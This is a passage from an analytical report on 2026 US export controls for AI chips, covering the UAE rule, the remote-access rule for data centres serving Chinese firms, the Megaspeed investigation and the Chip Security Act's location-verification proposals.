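BIS gave several reasons for the change, some of which had little to do with chip security. It wrote that the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury". This was the American name for the war on Iran, which began with American and Israeli strikes in February 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). BIS also called the UAE America's largest trading partner in the Middle East and "a major source of foreign direct investment", which it valued at over $1 trillion.

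That figure is too high for direct investment as economists usually measure it. Japan, the largest direct investor in the United States, had about $800 billion invested there at the end of 2024. BIS may also have counted shares, bonds or promised investments.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), added that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match investments in American AI infrastructure. The link to investment is unusually easy to establish here because the bureau included the economic aim among its stated reasons, which it did not do in the ethane case.

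BIS also gave more conventional reasons. It wrote that the UAE was a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods, and that a BIS export control officer in the country worked with local authorities to prevent diversion. These reasons bear directly on the risk of diversion. The war is less relevant, since a government can be a reliable partner against Iran and still do business with China. But rewarding an ally is a foreign policy aim, and ECRA allows export controls to serve such aims.

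### MGX and the Trump family's stablecoin

In one sentence of the rule, BIS said that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for chips and servers going to the UAE. It gave no reason for singling out the company.

MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and paid in a digital token called USD1. World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with President Trump's family, issues USD1 and keeps its value at one dollar. Issuers of such tokens, called stablecoins, usually put customers' dollars into safe assets and keep the interest. At 4 per cent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation.

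Senator Elizabeth Warren called the rule "corrupt". She said that the royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty, and that Trump had made $263 million in connection with that deal (CNBC, *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026). She called for Lutnick and Kessler, the head of BIS, to testify. Other Senate Democrats wanted hearings on whether the investments had influenced decisions on chips and arms sales.

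CNBC noted that the rule contains no evidence that these dealings influenced the Commerce Department. In response to similar charges, the White House has said that Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children and that there is no conflict of interest. MGX also got less than G42 did. It is not on the list of approved buyers and still needs licences, according to the law firm Steptoe in *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*.

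The sentence may have an innocent explanation, since MGX invests heavily in American AI companies and could be one of the main investors the UAE uses to keep its promise. But BIS did not offer that explanation. It often announces in advance how it will treat a whole class of applications, but here it named one company and published no criteria. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* takes this as a sign that BIS may favour more UAE companies through licensing policy without adding them to the list. The public evidence of a conflict of interest is stronger than the evidence that it affected the decision. Officials had other reasons to favour the UAE, and Abu Dhabi had lobbied for better treatment for years.

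### What the United States got

Trump administration officials argued that if the United States did not supply the Gulf, China would. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, defended the 2025 deals by saying that China of course wished it had made them (quoted in The Hill's *Trump walks ‘geopolitical tightrope’ in AI race*). The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump’s Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift* describes a broader belief within the administration that Biden's controls had held back American companies' sales and market share abroad.

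China could not have replaced the American chips in 2025, though. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* notes that Malaysia's plan for the first installation of Huawei AI chips outside China involved just 3,000 chips. The UAE expected more than 160 times as many American chips every year. As with the Diffusion Rule, the argument about Chinese competition is stronger over a longer period.

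Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argued that China's weakness gave Washington a chance to ask the Gulf states for concessions. The most detailed criticism of the July rule is that Washington largely failed to do so. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, write that it is unclear what the United States got in return. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. These critics accept that export controls can be used for bargaining, but they think the administration got too little for giving up control over computing power.

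If G42 does become an American company, that would be a gain, because the US government could oversee it more closely. BIS also keeps some leverage until April 2027, since it can refuse to renew G42's approval. But it cannot easily get back chips that G42 has already installed.

Chris McGuire, who led White House policy on chip exports under President Biden, had a different objection. He said the rule would worsen a severe chip shortage and slow American AI development, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). This objection applies most clearly to the chips that G42 buys for its own use. American companies will run many of the others, although in Abu Dhabi, where the US government has less control over them. The administration's promise of matching investment does not answer the objection, because money for American data centres does not make more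 chips available.

### Security conditions and the public record

Governments have published little about how G42 and Humain must protect their chips. The announcement of the Abu Dhabi campus, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, said the two governments would work together on customer checks and only large American cloud companies and approved providers would have access to the computing power. The White House said the UAE would bring its national security regulations closer to America's and prevent the diversion of American technology. According to the American Security Project, Humain, like G42, promised to divest from China, but the security and reporting requirements are unclear.

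The Commerce Department has not published the requirements it set for G42 and Humain in November 2025, whereas the Diffusion Rule set out its conditions in detail. Secrecy may help protect a data centre, but it also keeps outsiders from judging whether the conditions justify the sales. CEPA adds that BIS has too few people and too little money to enforce such conditions well.

The July rule made some of the conditions less important. Leber and colleagues point out that the government had used licences to impose security requirements on earlier shipments and to limit Chinese companies' remote access to UAE data centres, and that approved buyers no longer need those licences. They also expect the United States to find it harder to protect the weights of advanced models stored in the Gulf. BIS adopted a separate rule on remote access in November 2026.

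Sellers still need a licence if they know that the chips are for certain prohibited uses or users. Mondaq reports that Chinese-headquartered companies also still need licences to receive advanced chips in the UAE. In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, Combs (2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security and rejected what he called "inaccurate" commentary. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls the arrangement a "gold standard" for cooperation on AI. Both claims are hard to check without published standards or inspection results.

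### Where Saudi Arabia stands

Saudi Arabia has a similar investment bargain with the United States but not the UAE's new status, so the Saudi company Humain still needs licences. In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced plans to install about 27,000 processors using up to 84 megawatts (Hancock, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, 2026). Of that, 50 megawatts will serve an unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). The first phase was due to start before the end of 2026, and larger ones in mid-2027.

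Leber and colleagues expect Saudi Arabia, other Gulf states and Israel to ask for the same treatment as the UAE. But conditions have become less favourable. The war has made companies slower to invest in the region, and Jensen Huang, who had personally promoted Nvidia's Gulf deals, resigned as chief executive in November. Hancock reports that Gulf governments worry the upheaval at Nvidia will make Washington more reluctant to approve exports. Such reluctance would hurt Saudi Arabia more than the UAE, whose largest buyers can import chips without asking Washington for approval.

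## Worldwide licensing proposals and the remote-access rule of 2026

In early 2026 the Commerce Department considered asking buyers around the world for the kind of investment that the UAE and Saudi Arabia had promised. It drafted a rule requiring a licence for almost every AI chip sold abroad, but withdrew the draft in March. In November BIS issued a narrower rule on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies and on chip sales to five countries.

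### The March draft

The draft would have made companies seek American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Alper and Nellis, who saw a document describing the plan, reported for Reuters on 5 March that the requirements would depend on the size of the installation:

| Chips in the installation | What officials were considering |
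|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | A licence, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that stopped them from joining a larger cluster |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 | Visits from American export control officials |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in American AI data centres, or security guarantees |

If the chips were B200s, 200,000 of them would have about nine times the computing power that the Diffusion Rule allowed a middle-tier country by default over three years. Few projects outside the Gulf would have been that large. But the draft was harsher on close allies because, unlike the Diffusion Rule, it did not exempt them.

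Most of these conditions addressed diversion. Monitoring and visits make it harder to move chips unnoticed, and the limit on clustering would have stopped a smuggler from building a supercomputer out of many small orders. Investing in American data centres does not make diversion harder. Reuters described the last condition as investment "or" security guarantees. If governments could have chosen between the two, they could have invested instead of promising to protect the chips.

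The Commerce Department confirmed that it was debating new rules and said they would follow the Gulf deals rather than Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress think tank, thought the draft could help stop diversion and make the largest supercomputers more secure. But he considered the licence requirement too broad and worried that the administration wanted it for leverage over allies. *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that some people familiar with the draft also thought it was burdensome.

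The department withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason. A former official told Freifeld that the administration was probably divided over how to make American AI dominant while protecting national security. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that a current official called the discussions preliminary. The leaked draft is weak evidence of what the government would have done, but the department's public statement that officials were discussing how to formalise the Gulf approach is better evidence.

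### Faster licences for American bundles

Less than three weeks later, the Commerce Department invited companies to apply to the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump had created by executive order in July 2025. *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), a law firm's memo, explains the terms. Companies apply in groups, each led by an American firm and able to sell a complete package of chips, data systems, AI models, security and applications. The department promises faster licence reviews and priority for federal financing to the groups it selects, and the government will promote their packages abroad.

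The department presumes that a group's hardware is American enough if at least 51 per cent of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States. A package built around processors from Taiwan might not qualify, so the test gives companies a reason to make more equipment in the United States. American owners must also hold at least 51 per cent of the company that supplies the AI model. Chinese companies cannot join a group, and the package cannot include Chinese models, even ones that anyone can download. The department may favour proposals that would draw foreign customers away from Chinese suppliers.

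Faster review helps a buyer only if they need a licence and the ordinary process is slow. The memo mentions reports of large licensing backlogs and of many staff leaving the Commerce Department. A buyer who needs chips soon therefore has a reason to choose the American package, even if another supplier offers a better model or cheaper software. The March draft would have strengthened this incentive by requiring licences almost everywhere.

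Officials could reasonably review a sale faster if they had already vetted the seller. But the share of the hardware made in the United States does not affect whether the buyer will pass the chips to China's army. The programme's stated aims are to extend American leadership in AI and reduce other countries' dependence on adversaries' technology, so in this case at least, the government is open about using licences to promote exports.

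### Renting chips that China could not buy

The November rule closed a gap in the earlier controls. Since November 2023, companies had needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia, for example. But a Malaysian company could buy those chips and rent them to the Chinese company over the internet.

BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Both opinions came years before the AI chip controls, but they meant that by 2026 a Chinese developer could train a model on thousands of chips without importing any.

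### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) leaves the old opinions largely intact and regulates the chips instead. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

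BIS set the limit at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s or about 330 of the newer B200s. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 calculations at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model. The limit therefore fits the aim of keeping Chinese companies from training advanced models on rented chips.

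The rule does less to stop Chinese companies from running models they have already trained. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together the computing power of data centres linked to work as one. A Chinese company might still rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected data centres. That would be a poor way to train one large model, but it could work well for answering customers' questions.

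The rule also applies to data centres that already have their chips. If the operator starts renting too much computing power to Chinese companies, it needs a licence even though no chip has moved, because BIS treats the new use as a transfer within the country. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable".

The other main part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, or to transfer them within those countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they or their suppliers report the shipments. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, they must do this monthly. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

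| Who needs a licence | When |
|---|---|
| Suppliers of data centres that will exceed the limit for Chinese customers | From 19 November 2026 |
| Data centres that start to exceed the limit | From 19 November 2026 |
| Data centres that exceeded the limit before the rule came out | Within 90 days, by 17 February 2027 |
| Suppliers of chips to the five countries | From 19 November 2026 |

BIS allowed an extra 30 days for some shipments already on their way. Data centres that miss the February deadline "face future export restrictions", which would affect new chips but not the ones they already have. BIS did not ask for comments before issuing the rule, but it is accepting them until 19 January 2027 and could still change the details.

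### The Megaspeed investigation

BIS issued the rule while the Commerce Department was under pressure over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. American officials suspect Megaspeed of passing Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Megaspeed was also building a large data centre in Malaysia.

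In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Commerce paused its own inquiry at Justice's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). EconoTimes had found no reports of charges against either company by 11 November 2026.

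The case became a political problem that month, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Senator Maria Cantwell challenged the Commerce Department's handling of restrictions on Megaspeed. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal.

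The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content. Four days before BIS released the rule, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. But "long-awaited" suggests that officials had been considering such a rule well before the scandal, and the rental gap was a problem regardless of what Megaspeed had done.

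If Megaspeed did send chips to China, it broke rules that already existed, and the remote-access limit would have made little difference. The new licence requirement for Singapore and Malaysia is more relevant, because under it BIS could have reviewed Megaspeed's orders before Nvidia filled them. Better enforcement of the old rules might have worked too. According to the joint statement, prosecutors under President Trump have charged seventeen people in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips, so diversion is a danger whatever happened at Megaspeed. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police found no offence but barred Megaspeed's former chief executive from returning. Investigations in Singapore continue.

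### Is this a return to security?

The remote-access limit is the clearest security measure the Trump administration has added to the chip controls. It does not require anyone to invest in the United States or share revenue with the Treasury. BIS imposed it because Chinese companies could use rented chips to train models for weapons development and cyberattacks. It called the limit "a logical extension" of existing controls. BIS had used the same phrase for the Diffusion Rule, but it is more convincing here, since a Chinese developer can train the same model on a rented chip as on one it owns. The limit also covers data centres in the UAE, where the main buyers stopped needing chip licences in July.

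The November rule fits less well with the administration's other decisions. BIS had approved the sale of up to 75,000 Nvidia chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent for use in China. Under the rule, a data centre in Malaysia needs a licence to rent any of these companies more than the equivalent of 760 H100s. BIS will judge such applications case by case, which is more lenient than its policy of presumptively refusing sales of Blackwell chips to Chinese companies.

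BIS also exempted the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts, because it considered them less dangerous. This keeps the rule closer to its purpose, but the same chips can run a recommendation system one day and train a model the next. As with the H200 sales, BIS relies on companies to screen their own customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Treasury Secretary Bessent had called the H20 a "negotiating chip", and BIS released the rule shortly before Trump was due to travel to Asia and meet Xi, so the administration may have wanted something new to bargain with. It may equally have wanted to take the work away from a department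 under criticism. Representative John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule on security grounds and said that it would also protect "America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

### The choice of countries

BIS said the five countries had a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" but gave no country-by-country evidence, as Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out. The public case is strongest for Singapore and Malaysia. Smugglers reportedly sent chips to China from both countries, but they reportedly did so from the UAE too. BIS exempted the UAE's main buyers from their licence requirement four months before it added one for Singapore and Malaysia. It cited the UAE's work against diversion, but also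 its investment and its help in the war on Iran, so diversion alone does not explain why BIS treated these countries differently.

The exemption for American companies is harder to justify. The United States can inspect and punish its own companies more easily, and it will receive reports on their chips. But a Japanese company needs a licence for a data centre in Malaysia while an American competitor there does not, even though Japan is a close partner on chip controls. The Diffusion Rule would have let companies from allied countries qualify for special status too. A customer in Malaysia who wants computing power quickly now has a reason to rent it from an American company, or to buy a package from the American AI Exports Program.

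Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, warned that American restrictions would reduce demand for data centres across the region, most of all in Malaysia (박, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, 2026). Singapore said it did not condone companies using their links with the country to evade other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026).

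BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. Congress had banned imports from one company, Toshiba Machine, for breaking export rules, but this threat applies to whole countries. The threat is leverage used for a security purpose, since a government can avoid the penalties by stopping diversion. A few days before BIS released the rule, Malaysia was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips.

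## Bills to verify where chips are

BIS can require a licence for almost any AI chip sold abroad, but it has few ways to find out where a chip goes after the sale. The Chip Security Act, one of the three chip measures in the 2027 defence bill, would require a way to check where chips are. This is closely tied to the original purpose of the chip controls, since a ban on sales to China achieves little if smugglers can take the chips there. Nvidia and the Chinese government have objected to building tracking into chips, partly because a system that locates chips might come to be used to control them.

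### Evidence of smuggling

In one of several federal smuggling cases, a 2026 indictment accuses three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. One was an executive and another a senior employee. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the men allegedly deceived inspectors by showing them non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers after the real servers had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm.

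Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That many H100s would have nearly three times the computing power that the Diffusion Rule allowed Poland by default over three years. Smuggling would be a minor problem at the low end of the range and a serious failure of the controls at the high end. Officials can't tell how well the controls work without knowing which is true, and this is one reason to check where chips are.

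Paperwork does not reliably show where chips are, because many are resold several times. Nvidia sells some directly to customers and others through server builders or a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does unless they have "knowledge" of a planned diversion. BIS forbids companies to deliberately avoid that knowledge, but a company can honestly lose track of a chip after two or three sales. A tracking system would make it harder for companies to claim they did not know about a diversion.

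### Measuring distance by delay

One way to locate a chip uses the time a signal takes to reach it and return. Advanced AI chips already contain a secret key, unique to each chip, that lets them prove their identity. Nvidia or another chipmaker would set up trusted servers at known locations and update the chips' firmware, the built-in software that runs them. A check would have four steps:

1. The server generates a random number, signs it with its own key, sends it to the chip and records the time.
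2. The chip confirms that the message came from a trusted server, signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server records when the reply arrives and checks the chip's signature. The number is new each time, so an old reply will not pass.
4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the reply arrives 20 milliseconds after the server sent its message, the signal had at most 10 milliseconds to travel each way. In that time it could cover 200,000 × 0.010 = 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 2,000 kilometres from the server.

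Whether that is good enough depends on where the server is. A circle with a radius of 2,000 kilometres around Singapore contains all of Malaysia but also just reaches the southern tip of Hainan, a Chinese island. A reply in 10 milliseconds would put the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server and rule out Hainan too.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that indirect routes and busy networks also affect the delay. They make a chip look farther away than it is. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds to reach a server in Singapore could come from a nearby data centre with a poor connection or from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is where it should be, but a slow reply is weak evidence of where it is. Measuring delays to several servers can narrow the area further, which matters most near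 the borders of countries under export controls.

The method works only on chips that are installed and connected to a network, so it cannot detect a theft from a ship or a warehouse. It also does not reveal who is using a chip, so it would miss the rentals to Chinese companies that BIS restricted in November 2026. A chip that stops responding might be in China, broken or switched off, so somebody has to investigate. Avellar and Grunewald accept that people could evade any of these checks, but argue that a check is still useful if it makes smuggling more expensive.

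By one estimate, developing the firmware would cost less than $1 million, and running the servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing one too.

### Inspections and recalls

An inspector who visits a data centre can see which chips are there, but visits are slow and expensive for an agency as small as BIS. The Super Micro indictment also suggests that reading serial numbers is not enough. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check whether the equipment works and compare the people they meet with a list of names submitted in advance. Their proposal would reserve visits for risky exports and cases in which another check has raised suspicion.

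They also describe a cheaper method that needs no new technology in the chip. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office, which would return them after examination. BIS could detect a large diversion with a small sample. If a tenth of a company's chips had gone to China and BIS asked for 30 at random, it would have about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^30) of finding at least one missing.

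Recalls would interrupt some work, but data centres already replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45 per cent needed replacing each year. The main obstacle is that BIS would need a register of who owns each chip.

### How the bill changed

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led a companion bill in the House. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, lists further sponsors from both parties.

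The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), Cotton's original text, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export, without specifying a method. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a July draft, doubled the time and listed several acceptable methods. Huizenga used nearly the same terms in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), an August draft intended for that year's defence bill.

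The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a further version on 26 March 2026, by a vote of 42 to 0 according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, a page that tracks the bill. Rehman's (2026) critical blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main passages of that version. The table compares the three stages.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House draft, August 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 |
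|---|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Permit location verification | Show whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
| Deadline for requiring it | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What companies must report | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | The same | Any failure to confirm that nobody has diverted the chip, including evidence of tampering |
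| Deadline for the reporting rule | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| What Commerce does after the study | Must require any it finds appropriate, within two years | Must require any it identifies, within two years | May require any it finds appropriate, within two years |

The House drafts offered a choice of periodic inspections, company certificates, pings or another method that the Commerce Secretary found reliable. The committee version offered a similar choice, so the department could allow inspections and never require pings. Under the August draft, only companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries could use certificates, and they had to show that they kept secure control of the chips. Foreign competitors would have needed inspections or pings, so the draft favoured American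 cloud companies, much as the November 2026 rule on remote access does.

The committee also narrowed the bill's purpose. Under Cotton's text, an exporter licensed to send chips to Kuala Lumpur had to tell BIS if it learned they were in Bangkok. The committee's version concentrates on diversion to destinations of concern, which fits the stated reason for the controls better. But if a chip stops responding and the company still cannot confirm that nobody has diverted it after a reasonable time to repair the mechanism, the company must report this, even if it has no evidence of smuggling.

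Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the deadlines are too long. If Commerce took all the time allowed, it might not require improved mechanisms until four years after the act became law. Rehman also points out that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced. That is a weakness, though Commerce could correct it in its regulations. Negotiators were free to change the committee's wording when they put the act into the 2027 defence bill.

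### What industry said in public and in private

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up in discussions, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account.

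Foster is a sponsor of the bill and has an interest in showing that it would work. But the account is plausible, because in December 2025 Nvidia had already announced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers can use to monitor their chips across several data centres. The software could also indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

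Fleet Intelligence does not do what the bill requires, because Nvidia announced it as an opt-in service. An honest customer might install it to find overheating chips, but a smuggler has no reason to. Foster did not ask Nvidia why it had not voluntarily adopted such tools against smuggling. One possible reason is that a company that tracks its chips may lose some customers and will learn things it has to report.

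The industry association's description of the technology as "untested" is easier to defend than "infeasible". A prototype does not show how often a worldwide system would raise false alarms, and among millions of chips, many would fail to respond even if nobody smuggled any. But the prototype is some evidence that the technology is feasible, and inspections could be used instead.

Other critics worry more about security than feasibility. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could weaken the systems that depend on the chips, in the United States and allied countries. *Chip Wall* (Shao 2026), a note in a New York University law journal, criticises the bill on similar grounds. Firmware that answers outside messages does give attackers a new target. Both 2025 texts of the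 bill told the Commerce Department to study whether any further mechanisms would create new vulnerabilities, but neither required such a study before the first mechanisms became compulsory.

### Uses beyond smuggling

Most of the bill concerns diversion, but parts of it could support other policies. In both 2025 texts, the later study was meant partly to find mechanisms that would serve "any national security or foreign policy objective" the Secretary considered appropriate. Like similar wording in ECRA, this phrase puts almost no limit on the objectives.

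Cotton's text also required the department to examine "workload verification", meaning ways to check what kind of work a chip is doing, and a way to modify how illegally acquired chips work. Workload verification could reveal whether someone was training a large AI model, which is separate from whether someone had smuggled the chip. The August draft removed both functions but still required the department to study any other method it thought appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use", so officials could still have chosen to study them.

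The August draft from the U.S. House of Representatives also included a power that openly served industrial policy. The Secretary could use the foreign direct product rule against foreign AI chips if this was necessary to "ensure the global competitiveness" of American ones. The drafters may have feared, understandably, that buyers would choose untracked foreign chips. But the remedy would extend American export law to a foreign company's products because they were selling well.

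All three versions allowed Commerce to keep a record of where each exported chip was and who was using it. The record would help investigators, and Washington could also use it to see how much American computing power each country had. That information could be useful in trade talks, and the 2025 texts did not restrict that use. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because it could help verify future AI treaties.

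Some supporters want to use verification to decide how many chips a country may buy. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, proposed cutting the licence-free allowance for a company in a less trusted country from the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year to 200. The company could still buy the other 1,500 if those chips had a "High Security" certificate. This would be leverage, but a country could meet the condition by making diversion harder.

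### From a location check to an off switch

Under a clause in the August draft, nothing in it could be read as requiring the Secretary to demand mechanisms that would undermine a chip's cybersecurity or might hinder its operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing limits what a chip can do outside an approved area.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The clause it quotes says only that the bill does not oblige the Secretary to require a kill switch, which still leaves the Secretary free to require one. BIS can also attach conditions to export licences under ECRA, and the clause does not remove that power. To prohibit such features, the bill would have to forbid the government to demand them under any law.

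A location check creates a record on a server, and a person then decides whether to investigate. A chip with an off switch would stop or slow down on its own or on command. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* describes designs in which a chip determines its own location and restricts itself if it is in a prohibited area. A false alarm from such a chip could stop a hospital's computers, whereas one from a location check might bring an inspector to the hospital's data centre.

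A location check and an off switch would both need a secret key in the chip, firmware that the owner cannot easily replace and a connection to a trusted server. A chipmaker that had built the check could turn it into an off switch by adding code that blocked the chip's functions until a valid message arrived. That would still take careful engineering, especially if the code had to resist removal.

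Newsroom America reports that Foster plans to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips. A system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. Depending on the design, the government might be able to disable a chip by refusing to renew its licence. This would give Washington leverage that it now lacks over chips already installed abroad, such as G42's in Abu Dhabi. Congress would have to pass the bill, so the change would at least happen in public.

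### Backdoors and foreign trust

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's location and remote shut-off technology as mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

Nvidia denied the charge, saying "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It argued that such features would help hackers and damage trust in American technology, and compared them to the Clipper chip of the 1990s.

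The comparison to Clipper fits an off switch better than a location check. Clipper was designed to let the government read private conversations, whereas a chip answering a location ping only has to sign a random number and does not have to access the customer's data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund agrees with Nvidia that chips should not have backdoors, but does not consider location verification to be one. But a foreign customer may not be able to confirm that the firmware does nothing else, so a government that distrusts Washington would have to take the word of an American company that Washington can regulate.

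China's reaction is weak evidence of how other buyers would respond. Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and it accused Nvidia long before any tracking requirement had become law. It found the bill a convenient argument, but would probably have remained suspicious if the bill had been dropped. For buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf, tracking could become a reason to switch to Chinese chips as those chips improve.

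Supporters reply that tracking could bring these buyers more chips. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, said that with verification the United States could sell more to partly trusted countries without supplying its adversaries. In his bill, Cotton also anticipated "streamlined and larger shipments" for more countries. But the bill only required the Commerce Department to report any recommendations for loosening the controls, so a country could accept the tracking and still not get the chips.

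## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

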